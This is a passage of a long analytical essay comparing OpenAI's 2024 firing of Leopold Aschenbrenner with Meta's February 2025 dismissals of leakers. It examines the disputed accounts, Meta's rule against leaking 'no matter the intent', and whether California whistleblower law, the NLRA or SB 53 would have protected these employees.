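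OpenAI's board had already had a similar problem. *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz's review of the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, quotes a passage about an employee who pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then a director, to ask if she knew about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it.

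Raising a concern means telling someone, and the directors were entitled to hear this one. A warning for writing to the board would therefore be a penalty for raising the concern, even if OpenAI described it as a matter of procedure. Aschenbrenner also says HR called it racist to worry about Chinese spying, which would be an objection to the concern itself, regardless of whom he told.

The written warning may have been mostly about his tone, which he concedes could have been more diplomatic, and he may remember it as being about the board because that was what had angered the leadership. In that case OpenAI's distinction would be more plausible, but the company would still have to explain why it gave the warning only after the memo reached the board, when the leaders who had read the memo earlier had mostly told him it was helpful.

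### Which security incident he meant

The dates are also a problem. The New York Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board "after the breach", referring to the hack of early 2023. The next day, Morris wrote that the breach had led Aschenbrenner to send it. Bedigan wrongly dated the hack to 2024.

OpenAI says that it had dealt with the hack before Aschenbrenner joined, and a remark he made in another context supports this. He told Patel that he left "right before my cliff", meaning the date when an employee first gains ownership of shares, usually one year after starting. If his cliff was at one year, he joined in roughly April or May 2023, when the hack was probably already over. He might have joined just in time for the April meeting at which executives told the staff about it.

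The simplest explanation is still that he meant a different incident, later in 2023, which OpenAI has not made public. The footnote to the podcast transcript also suggests this, but outsiders cannot check whether such an incident happened.

He could instead have meant the hack, and learned of it, or of how serious it was, only after he had joined and written the memo. But he told Patel that the incident "occurred" a few weeks after the memo, which would be an odd way to describe learning about something that had happened months before. Or he may have got the order wrong, and written the memo because he had heard about the hack. That would make him a less reliable witness on other details, including the exact words OpenAI used when it fired him. The footnote counts against both readings if the removed link was to a report of the hack, but it does not describe the link.

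If he did mean a later incident, OpenAI ended its statement by answering a claim he never made. This was not necessarily evasive, since Bourgeois was responding to a newspaper that was writing about the hack and had connected the two.

These readings bear on whether he had good reason to go to the board, but none of them changes what the prior warning was for or how much it counted in April 2024. The directors would have learned less from him if they had already heard about the only serious incident. Even then, a briefing from executives on one hack differs from an employee's argument that the company's defences were generally too weak, and by his account the memo prompted the board to ask questions.

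### Other explanations for the firing

The board crisis is the most obvious alternative explanation. Woo and Palazzolo reported that the two firings were among the first staffing changes to become public since Altman returned to the board in March. Aschenbrenner had not signed the employees' letter, though he says he was pressured to. If he is right about the lawyer's questions, someone at OpenAI still wanted to know about his part in the crisis about five months later.

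Refusing to sign was not enough by itself to get someone fired. Aschenbrenner thought that Leike had not signed either, and Leike continued to lead the superalignment team until he resigned in May, though OpenAI may have been more willing to lose a junior researcher than the head of a team. It is quite plausible that the refusal contributed to the firing, but there is no evidence that it was decisive.

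The crisis may also help explain why a memo to the board caused so much anger. Sutskever testified about that period in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. According to the published excerpts, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent his document on Altman's alleged dishonesty only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of their discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". One section was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", referring to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. This is weak evidence that OpenAI punished criticism, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and did not check the episode with a colleague who, according to the document, had been present. But it shows how little some senior people trusted each other. If Aschenbrenner's memo reached the board at around that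 time, executives could well have seen it as a move against them and missed or ignored its points about security.

His manner is another possible reason for the firing. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was "never afraid to be astringent at meetings" and annoyed his superiors to an alarming degree, and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Aschenbrenner accepts that he annoyed people. He says he repeatedly raised security concerns, pressed leaders to keep the company's public commitments, and asked whether it should be partnering with dictatorships to build the infrastructure for AGI.

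Some colleagues liked the same quality. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the time, told Goldman that a plan to make ChatGPT's writing easier to identify had languished until Aschenbrenner took it on. OpenAI presumably saw some value in this quality too, since it promoted him. His abrasiveness probably made managers less lenient, but it is difficult to treat it as a separate cause because so much of the friction was about security and the company's promises.

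Finally, OpenAI may have fired Aschenbrenner because it believed he had leaked confidential information. The company's belief matters more to this explanation than whether the document was in fact confidential. If OpenAI sincerely exaggerated a small leak, it was harsh, or perhaps foolish, but it was not using the leak as a pretext. Such a belief would explain why OpenAI opened a disciplinary case. It would explain why the company fired him only if OpenAI normally fired people for a first leak of that size, and the remark he reports suggests that it did not.

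OpenAI most likely regarded the document as a real breach and fired him, rather than warning him a second time, because he had already been warned. Bad feeling over the board crisis and his manner may have made the decision easier. If so, the memo mattered more than OpenAI admits, but this does not show that the leak was an excuse.

Both sides have reasons to slant the story. Aschenbrenner gave his account on the day he published a long series of essays, and he was also launching an investment firm based on his view of AGI. Part of the interview is about Chinese spying on AI companies, and being fired for warning about that is good publicity. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected him of preparing these projects while he was still at OpenAI. On the other hand, he says he gave up shares worth nearly a million dollars rather than sign the agreement that came with them. That is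 good evidence that he wanted to be free to speak, though his account could still be partly mistaken.

OpenAI had just as much at stake. It issued its denial when the Times was about to reveal a hack that the company had kept from the public for more than a year. Admitting then that a security warning had contributed to an employee's firing would have been very damaging. The denial also carried little risk, because outsiders could not check anything it said about the firing.

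### What would settle it

OpenAI should have most of the relevant documents. The most useful would be the written warning, if there was one, because it should record what Aschenbrenner had done wrong. If the warning was for sharing the memo with the board, OpenAI can no longer separate the concern from the way he raised it. If it was for insults or careless handling of sensitive details, his account is seriously misleading. Notes from the dismissal meeting would show whether anyone made the remark about a firing and not a warning. Any draft that recommended dismissal before the prior warning came up would count heavily against his account.

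The lawyer's instructions, particularly if dated, would help establish whether the suspected leak was a pretext, because they would show whether OpenAI began with the leak or with Aschenbrenner himself. How it penalized other people for a first leak, including Izmailov if it was his first, would show whether a warning was really the usual response. Its 2023 log of security incidents would clarify the order of events.

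Former directors could confirm part of the story. If Aschenbrenner sent the memo before November 2023, the recipients could have included McCauley or Helen Toner, who would know whether they received it and whether they then pressed the executives about security. Fortune reported that both gave evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, but that case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. Lawyers questioned Sutskever closely about the autumn of 2023, but the published excerpts of his deposition do not mention Aschenbrenner, and neither does Mowshowitz's review of the New Yorker investigation. Goldman's October 2025 profile adds several colleagues' opinions of Aschenbrenner, but nothing from the lawyer, the HR person or whoever decided to fire him.

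## Meta's dismissals and a rule that disregards intent

Aschenbrenner gave his account in an interview, but none of the roughly twenty people Meta dismissed in February 2025 appears to have told their side in public. Employees repeatedly leaked what Meta's executives told staff in the weeks before the dismissals, so those statements are well documented.

### The all-hands meeting and the warnings

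On 30 January 2025, Zuckerberg held a meeting for all Meta staff. Several news outlets obtained recordings almost immediately. "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?" he said in audio obtained by 404 Media, a technology news site. He added that he would avoid some subjects because they were "value-destroying" for him to talk about.

Meta had already changed the format of the meeting because of leaks. It turned off comments on the live stream and skipped questions that it thought would be "unproductive" if they got out, according to *Mark Zuckerberg whined about leaks at Meta as company promised firings* (Baio, 2025). Quartz, citing the New York Times, wrote that Meta had abolished the system in which Zuckerberg took the questions that got the most staff votes, but 404 Media described a poll on questions submitted beforehand, which let him address the "main themes". The poll may have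 replaced the older vote. Either way, staff would have found it harder to make him answer a specific question that was awkward for him.

Much of what he said about AI was about business. He predicted that a "highly intelligent and personalized" assistant would reach a billion users in 2025, and that whoever reached that number first would have a lasting advantage. PetaPixel's *Meta Fires 20 Employees for Leaking Private Meetings* suggested that he probably did not want competitors to read these remarks. But he had told investors much the same the day before, on an earnings call whose transcript Fortune (2025) published.

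He also said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would start writing code at Meta that year. When someone asked whether this could lead to layoffs, he said it was hard to tell but that Meta would still need engineers (Shibu, 2025, *‘There Are Repercussions’*). He did not expect DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a comparable model cheaply, to change how much Meta spent on AI. He said Meta could read about DeepSeek's methods and use them itself.

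Later that day Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, warned staff in a memo that the company would act against leakers. He wrote that leaks demoralised teams and wasted time, and that Meta had recently dismissed employees who leaked confidential information and "exfiltrated sensitive documents" (copied them out of the company's systems) (Pringle, 2025, *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel*). Someone soon leaked the memo to The Verge. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pointed staff to The Verge's story about the meeting as proof that changing the format had been "the right call".

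Bosworth returned to the subject in February, at a question-and-answer session that an employee also recorded and leaked. The Verge's *Meta goes to war with leakers* quotes him lamenting "a tremendous number of leaks" and telling staff Meta was "making progress on catching people". He said people who leaked to pressure the company into changing something were more likely to achieve the opposite.

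Meta announced the dismissals on 27 February. Arnold, its spokesperson, told The Verge that the company regularly reminded employees that its policies forbade leaking internal information, "no matter the intent", as Roush quotes him.

### What Meta left out

Meta did not disclose the names of the twenty, what they had allegedly leaked or to whom, how it had identified them, or whether any of them worked on AI. It is also unclear whether the twenty included the people whose dismissal Rosen had mentioned in January.

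Some news outlets specified who received the leaks, though Meta's statement did not. eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* reported Meta as saying that the workers had leaked "to the media", but the statement it quoted said only "outside the company", which can also include an employee's own family. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*, wrote that they had leaked to the press and other parties.

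Riley Berton, a software engineer, wrote in a LinkedIn post in mid-March 2025 that Meta had just fired him for sending his wife part of an internal post by Zuckerberg about stricter performance reviews. He had sent it on 14 January, and Business Insider and The Verge had reported on the same post after someone else leaked it. According to Business Today's *'Terminated day before bonus payout'* (2025), Berton had recently received an "Exceeds Expectations" rating, and his last day was the day before his bonus was due.

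NDTV's *Meta Employee Says He Was Fired For Sharing Already Public Info* said the news had already been widely reported when he told his wife. Berton's own claim was slightly weaker. He wrote that Business Insider published its story "right about the time" he sent the message, which he offered as proof that he was not its source. If he messaged his wife first, even by a few minutes, the news was not yet public. Even so, it is hard to see what harm the message did unless she passed it on.

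Meta has not publicly responded to Berton's account, and he is the only source for it. The company dismissed him about two weeks after its announcement, so he was probably not one of the twenty, though he may be one of the further cases that Arnold expected. He also claimed that "hundreds" of employees had lost their jobs in similar ways. No public evidence supports that number.

His post is also the best clue to how Meta finds leakers. He wrote that he would have kept his job if his wife had read the text over his shoulder, or even if he had let a reporter photograph his laptop. He had also heard that Meta had fired people for pasting the text into Apple's Notes app, which copied it to Apple's servers. This suggests that Meta was looking for electronic traces of text leaving its systems. Gazetteer SF's *Meta is assembling a new team to hunt down leakers* describes job advertisements consistent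 with this for an "Insider Trust" group, including one for an engineer to build better detection tools and carry out internal investigations.

A search for electronic traces will catch careless and unsuspecting people more easily than careful leakers. Aschenbrenner shared his brainstorming document from his work account, and OpenAI found it in his files. An employee who photographs a screen with a private phone leaves far fewer traces.

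No lawsuit by any of the twenty has become public, and Meta does not appear to have announced another round of dismissals for leaking. Leaks continued, and in August 2026 Reuters reported that Meta executives had considered cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving much of their work to AI. The investigation, which bdnews24 carried as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), was based on internal planning documents and people familiar with them.

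### Whether the leaks were about AI safety

No public evidence links the leaks behind the February dismissals to concerns about AI safety, though some of the twenty dismissed employees may have leaked something about the dangers of AI. The leaks that reached the press in those weeks were about product plans, performance reviews, diversity programmes, content moderation and Zuckerberg's remarks to staff.

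The case matters to people who work on AI because Meta's rule also applies to those who build and test its models. The rule could cover leaks like the one six months later, in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters story, which Dawn published as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children and false medical information. Meta later said the passage about children was an error.

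The source of that document is unknown, but may have been an employee or a contractor, since the rules were written for both. An employee who leaked it to protect children would have broken the rule Arnold described, as would one who leaked an advertising plan for money.

### The argument for ignoring intent

"No matter the intent" could mean that Meta ignores the motive for a deliberate disclosure, or that it also ignores whether the person meant to disclose anything. Ignoring only motive is much easier to defend. Someone who pastes a post into a notes app may not know that a copy is going to Apple, and dismissal does little to discourage mistakes that people do not know they are making.

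Arnold said that leaking broke Meta's policies whatever the intent, but he did not say that every leak led to dismissal. A company can disregard intent in deciding whether someone broke a rule and still consider it in choosing the penalty. A police officer, for example, may reasonably give only a warning to a driver who was speeding to get a sick passenger to hospital. If Berton's account is accurate, Meta gave his intent little weight when it chose his penalty.

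Meta has not published a full defence of the rule, but its executives have made much of the case for it in their remarks. The case is that motives are hard to verify, a leak's harm does not depend on its motive, exceptions invite abuse, and open discussion inside a company needs confidentiality.

Employers judge intent in other cases, such as when deciding whether a false expense claim was a mistake or an attempt to steal. A leaker's intent is hard to know, because anyone who is caught has a reason to claim a good cause and many people have mixed motives. An employee could be sincerely worried about users and also furious about the layoffs. But the company can look at whether the leaker took money, tried to hide the transfer or had already raised the problem internally. If the motive is still unclear, the company can refuse to give the employee the benefit of the doubt, which is different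 from refusing to consider the evidence at all.

The premise about harm is stronger, because a competitor who reads an unreleased product plan learns the same things whether the sender was greedy or naive. Rosen's point about demoralised teams could apply even to a leak that contained nothing new, because colleagues would still know that someone had broken their trust.

However, motive often affects what people leak and to whom. Someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous product has no need to include its source code. Aschenbrenner says he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing his document, which someone trying to help a competitor would be unlikely to do. And if the rule is meant to prevent harm, Meta should consider how much harm each leak does. The leak of Zuckerberg's forecast about AI assistants could have done very little, since investors had heard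 it the day before. Arnold said the twenty had shared "confidential information", but he described a ban on leaking "internal information", a broader category that, read literally, would include trivial details about the workplace.

In February, Bosworth argued that Meta should not change its policies in response to leaks. He said the company had always played "the repeat game", in which the same people deal with each other repeatedly, so giving way once affects what they do next time. Some governments refuse to pay ransoms for the same reason, because a payment may free one hostage but encourage more kidnappings. The argument also applies to forgiving leakers. If Meta excused everyone who had a good cause, more people would leak, and they would prepare a justification in advance.

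The comparison to a ransom is flawed because paying a ransom is only a loss, whereas a company benefits from correcting a dangerous policy, even if a leak forced the correction. Meta changed its chatbot rules after Reuters exposed them. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) complained that the company had made retractions only after the rules came to light, and Senator Ed Markey made the same complaint in another letter. So Bosworth's warning that leaks tend to prevent change was wrong in at least one important case. Anyone at Meta who followed the story would have learned that leaking can work, which the company could have avoided by correcting the rules before anyone leaked them.

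A narrow exception is also harder to abuse than a general excuse for good intentions. An employee who sold a product plan would struggle to pass the sale off as a report to a safety regulator. But even a narrow exception could be abused, because an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might make such a report in the hope of protection.

Zuckerberg told staff that he wanted to "talk about stuff openly" but could not do so if everything leaked. This is plausible, and employees who had leaked nothing lost their live comments along with those who had. But a meeting on this scale probably could never have been confidential. If each of Meta's roughly 72,000 employees independently had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking a recording, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99.9%. Even if the threat of dismissal made each of them ten times less likely to leak, it would still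 be about 51%.

Confidentiality is more realistic in a team of ten, where people may need to speak frankly about a failed safety test, but even there it may not depend mainly on penalties. John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted a reader at Netflix who said that almost nothing leaked there because the staff did not want to leak. One employee's impression is weak evidence, but The Verge reported that morale at Meta had suffered from the layoffs and Zuckerberg's policy changes, so resentment may well have been causing leaks that a stricter rule would not address.

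These premises make a good case that good intentions should not be a complete defence for leaking. They do not justify ignoring intent when choosing the penalty, and they give even less reason to ignore what was leaked and who received it.

### Three cases

If an employee sells a product plan to a rival, Meta would be right to dismiss them. A company that considered intent would also be right to do so, because the sale is good evidence of a bad motive. The case is harder if an engineer gives the plan away because they sincerely believe the rival will build a safer product. Dismissal still seems fair, because the rival gains the same advantage and the engineer has decided alone to give away work that belongs to the company. Meta's rule therefore works well for commercial secrets that go to a competitor.

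Leaking a recording of the all-hands meeting is a less clear case. An employee who sends it to a reporter almost certainly knows that Meta forbids this and expects the reporter to publish it. Dismissal is one reasonable response, since the company can no longer trust that person with its meetings. But much of what Zuckerberg said was already public, and the employee may have thought that people outside Meta ought to hear its plans for working with the Trump administration. These would be reasons to consider a warning for a first offence. Sending the same recording to a spouse who is worried about layoffs would be much less serious, mainly because the sender does not expect anyone to publish it.

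The rule fails if it stops an employee from sending evidence of danger to a regulator. Suppose an engineer's tests show that a chatbot encourages children to hurt themselves, and managers release it anyway. Sending the results to the responsible agency without permission would be a leak, but it would do little commercial harm because a regulator does not compete with Meta and can usually keep business secrets confidential. Colleagues may become more reluctant to put bad results in writing, but that harm is much smaller than the harm of leaving the agency unaware of the danger.

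The engineer's motive hardly matters here either. If they reported the chatbot out of spite after missing a promotion, the agency would need the results just as much. So the rule needs an exception for anyone who sends evidence of serious danger to a body able to deal with it, not just for people with good intentions. Meta could add this exception and keep the words "no matter the intent".

Arnold did not mention any such exception, but a short press statement does not contain the whole policy, and US law limits what a company can punish regardless of its policy. In April 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg about agreements that discourage whistleblowers from going to Congress or regulators, and noted that he had written to OpenAI on the same subject in August 2024.

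Meta has been sued once over a report to a regulator, by someone it had not accused of leaking. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, lost his job in February 2025. He had told Zuckerberg less than two months earlier that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). He alleges that Meta used poor performance as a pretext for firing him. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 without settling why Meta fired him. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported the kinds of violation the law covers.

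The leak of the chatbot rules combines the two harder cases, because the rules were evidence of danger and they went to a reporter. A regulator might have dealt with them more discreetly, but the public might never have seen them. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because documents like it are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. If the source was an employee who had objected internally and got nowhere, dismissing them would be hard to justify. An employee who went straight to the press would have a weaker defence, though still a much better one than someone who leaked details of an ordinary meeting.

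### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI, April 2024 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Number dismissed** | Two | "Roughly 20", with more expected |
| **Public explanation** | None at first; in July 2024, a denial that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his departure | A spokesperson's statement, on the record |
| **Detail of the charge** | By Aschenbrenner's account, one document and one line in it; nothing about Izmailov | Sharing confidential information outside the company |
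| **Contrary account** | A long one from Aschenbrenner; none from Izmailov | None from the twenty; one from Berton, whom Meta dismissed later |

Meta dismissed more people, but OpenAI dismissed a larger share of its staff. Meta's 20 dismissals were about 0.03% of its workforce. OpenAI's two would have been about 0.26% of the 770 employees it had in November 2023. OpenAI had probably grown by April, but the share would still have been several times Meta's.

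Outsiders can try to check Aschenbrenner's account, but they have nothing to check about the twenty employees Meta dismissed. Those employees' silence, like Izmailov's, is weak evidence of guilt, so the fact that nobody has contradicted Meta is little reason to conclude that it had the stronger case.

The companies may also have differed in how they chose the penalty. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI would only have warned him if he had not already had a warning. Berton mentions no earlier warning, and he sent the message to his wife about two weeks before Rosen's memo. Meta had presumably given him its usual reminders, but by his account it went straight to dismissal for something much less harmful than a leak to the press. He may have left out an earlier offence, or Meta may have known of other messages.

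Meta could answer some of these questions without identifying anyone. It could publish how many of the twenty had leaked to journalists, competitors, or family and friends, and whether it gave anyone a lesser penalty for a similar leak. OpenAI's case involved only two people, both already named in the press, so publishing such figures would have revealed what it accused each of them of.

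## Whether the law would have protected these employees

OpenAI and Meta are based in California, so California law probably governs most of these dismissals, though Meta has not disclosed where the twenty employees worked. The state's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers from punishing employees for protected disclosures. According to FindLaw's text of the law, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the disclosure reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. The employee must also make it to a public body such as a regulator or the police, to someone with authority over the employee, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

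### Why poor security may break no law

California courts have read the requirement about violations generously. In 2012 the California Court of Appeal considered a suit by a former community college dean. The trial judge had told the jury that the law protected her only if she had spoken up for the public good and not for personal reasons. The appeal court said this was wrong, because an employee who reports a suspected violation out of spite has the same protection as one who wants to help. Meta's rule against leaking also applies regardless of intent.

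The law can also protect an employee who is reasonably mistaken about what it covers. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which an employee complained about unequal pay under a statute that covers only gaps linked to gender, race or ethnicity. The employee won on appeal because a reasonable belief was enough.

The report also does not have to tell its recipient anything new. A nightclub employee complained to the owner that she had not been paid for three shifts, and the owner fired her. Justice Liu recounts in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* that the lower court took "disclose" to mean revealing something new. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading, according to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Adopts Broader Definition of "Disclosure" Under State Whistleblower Law*. So it would not matter legally whether OpenAI's directors already knew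 everything in the security memo.

The employee must still believe that someone has broken a law. In the dean's case, the court held that section 1102.5 protects only reports about policies the employee reasonably thinks are unlawful, not just unwise or wasteful. It also held that merely trying to find out whether a practice is legal is not protected.

The security memo faces a serious problem under section 1102.5, because in 2023 no general American law required a company to guard its own trade secrets. A drinks company that keeps its secret recipe in an unlocked drawer has probably not broken the law. Model weights are far more dangerous than a recipe, but the section contains no exception for dangerous material.

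California requires businesses to take reasonable care of certain personal data, and a company that misleads customers about its security may be breaking consumer law. But the memo, as Aschenbrenner describes it, was about model weights and algorithmic secrets. OpenAI may not have broken these laws even when it was hacked in early 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the company did not tell the FBI because, it said, the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and posed no threat to national security.

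### The document, the think tank and the recording

Of the four acts, only sending the security memo to board members has much chance of protection under section 1102.5, because the other three involved recipients the section does not cover.

Aschenbrenner shared the brainstorming document with three outside researchers, who had no authority over him and did not work for OpenAI or the government. The section would not have protected him for sharing it with them, even if the document had accused the company of a crime. If such exchanges were normal at OpenAI, the firing would be less fair, but the document would still not be a protected disclosure. The section also allows employers to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a trade secret in the document would have weakened his position further.

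Courts are sometimes more tolerant when an outsider merely holds documents for someone who is reporting to the authorities. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, reported his employer to its regulator and also put bank information on his girlfriend's computer. According to Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures*, she never looked at it, and the court declined to throw out his whistleblower defence for that disclosure. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted comments on his ideas rather than a place to store evidence.

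The statute is even less likely to cover his conversation with someone at a think tank, because predicting that AGI will become a government project does not reveal any violation. The First Amendment would not help him either, since it restrains the government, not private employers. His best argument would come from two other sections of the Labor Code, 1101 and 1102, which forbid employers to control their employees' political activities. Those sections would probably protect a researcher who campaigned to nationalise AI companies, but telling a colleague in the field what one expects to happen looks more like forecasting than politics. His claim would be stronger if OpenAI had objected because it disliked the policy.

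A Meta employee who gave a recording of the January 2025 meeting to the press would also struggle to claim protection. Section 1102.5 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to protect two Boeing employees who had gone to the media. That case concerned a federal corporate fraud law, but the judge in Erhart's case relied on it when rejecting his argument that alleged leaks to the New York Times were protected. Whistleblowers Blog's *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* criticised the Boeing decision for ignoring earlier cases, including one in which the same court had protected a press conference under anti-discrimination law. An employee who takes a complaint to the press may therefore still be protected, depending on which law they rely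 on.

The National Labor Relations Act is a more promising source of protection for some of Meta's staff. This federal law gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to journalists. It excludes supervisors, roughly those with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others.

An engineer could plausibly claim protection for giving a reporter Zuckerberg's answer about AI agents and layoffs if they did so as part of a shared effort by worried colleagues. The claim would be much weaker for leaking his remarks about DeepSeek, which have little to do with working conditions. If the engineer sent the whole recording, Meta could say it had fired them for leaking the business information in it.

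### Aschenbrenner's account under the California test

Suppose that everything Aschenbrenner told Patel is true, and that he sued OpenAI under section 1102.5. He would have to show that he reported to a covered recipient, that he reasonably believed he was revealing a violation, and that the report contributed to his firing. OpenAI could then try to show that it would have fired him anyway.

The fact that the researcher went to board members should not weaken his claim much. A single director cannot normally give a researcher orders, so OpenAI could argue that the "couple of board members" had no authority over him. But the board as a whole controlled the company and could remove its chief executive. In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal cited in the dean's suit, an employee of the Los Angeles housing authority won after reporting a contractor's improprieties to the authority's commissioners.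 That precedent applies only partly, because a public employee's report to their employer counts as a report to the government. Still, it would be odd for the law to protect complaints to managers but not complaints to the people who supervise those managers.

The claim would probably fail on the second point. In the interview, Aschenbrenner did not call the company's security illegal or say that the memo mentioned any law. If the memo described, for example, customers' conversations that anyone at the company could copy, he might reasonably have believed that OpenAI was breaking its duty to protect personal data. Calling the situation unlawful in the memo would not have been enough without supporting facts.

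His evidence is much stronger on causation. Section 1102.6, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires an employee to show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor. In the leading case, Wallen Lawson, who looked after a paint manufacturer's products in hardware stores, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline, and the company later fired him for poor performance.

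A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that his employer's claim of poor performance was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Lawson did not have to show this. An employee can satisfy the contributing-factor test even if the employer also had legitimate reasons.

The evidence that the leak was a pretext is weak, but under section 1102.6 Aschenbrenner could accept that OpenAI really did object to the brainstorming document and still win on causation. He says the company told him that he was fired, rather than warned again, because of the prior warning, which would be close to an admission.

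OpenAI's best reply would be about intent, which Kruger confirmed the employee must still prove. Whoever chose the penalty may have considered only the number of offences. But if sending the memo to the board was a protected disclosure, the warning he received for it was probably unlawful retaliation. A court could then hold OpenAI responsible for relying on that warning later, even if the second decision-maker did not intend to retaliate.

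OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have fired him for legitimate and independent reasons. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), adds that the employer must show it would have done so "anyway at that time". It would not be enough for OpenAI to show that he was annoying and would probably have lost his job by the end of the year.

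On his account this defence fails, because OpenAI would only have warned him if he had not already had a warning. The company could point to his alleged evasiveness in the investigation or his talk with the think tank, neither of which depends on the memo. It could also show that it normally fired people for a first leak. Izmailov's case might be its best example, but to use it OpenAI would have to say what he leaked. The company loses little by withholding that outside court, but in a lawsuit it would have to prove its defence.

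Employers sometimes meet the higher standard. An analyst for Sacramento County claimed the county fired her for complaining that her work was below her grade. The California Court of Appeal ruled for the county, and SHRM's *Terminated employee cannot bring whistleblower retaliation claim to trial* attributes the result to undisputed evidence that the county would have dismissed her anyway. Any evidence from OpenAI that it would have dismissed its employees anyway would be heavily disputed.

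So Aschenbrenner would have an unusually good case that he was fired over his report, but the law probably did not protect that report. Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta failed for a similar reason.

### The same facts under SB 53

California's SB 53 was written to address this kind of problem, but it took effect in January 2026 and does not apply to firings in 2024. Its employee protections apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI qualifies today but may not have in 2023, because GPT-4 was probably trained with fewer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

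| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can report** | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| **What they can report** | A violation of a statute or regulation | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers |
| **Who can receive it** | A government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or another employee able to investigate or correct the problem | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee able to investigate or correct the problem |
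| **Trade secrets** | Excluded | No equivalent exclusion |

Aschenbrenner would have a good argument that he was a covered employee. The Star describes him as a technical program manager working to ensure that future AI does not cause serious harm. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The superalignment team studied similar problems. OpenAI could object that doing long-term research did not make him responsible for actual incidents, but "addressing" a risk is a broad term.

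SB 53 does not require the report to be about the risk the employee works on. A researcher who works on controlling future models can therefore report that current models are easy to steal. A salesperson who notices the same weakness cannot use SB 53's protections, but can still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53.

A risk of stolen weights does not automatically qualify as a catastrophic risk. The danger must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The model itself must also do one of three things in that incident:

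- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A foreign government that stole the weights to catch up with American companies would cause none of these harms, even if OpenAI's shareholders lost large sums, since SB 53 explicitly excludes losses in share value. The memo would have needed to say what could happen next, for instance that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it to help make a biological weapon. The law covers risks from how a developer stores its models, so careless storage can count as the first step toward such a harm. The definition might not cover a spy who used the stolen model to hack a power grid while directing each step, because the model would be under human oversight.

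The argument would be easier to make about a 2026 model than about GPT-4, because newer models can do more. It would be hardest to make about algorithmic secrets, because someone who steals those still has to train a model, and the harm would come from that model instead of the developer's.

The definition of a critical safety incident includes theft if it leads to injury or, in the employee protections, damage to property. But that definition helps decide which employees are covered and does not by itself make a risk of theft reportable.

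An employee may have a better chance of protection when reporting a broken rule. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights, and to follow it. A company that promises to restrict access to its weights and then lets hundreds of employees copy them has broken the law, even if no one could die as a result. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

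Aschenbrenner's complaint fits this part of the law fairly well. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI called security its top priority but did not put it first when basic measures needed serious resources. In 2026, an employee could compare the company's conduct with its published framework and report the difference. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. If a company commits to little in its framework, it may comply even with weak security, and the employee would have to argue that the danger was catastrophic.

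SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A general claim that security comes first would be hard to prove false.

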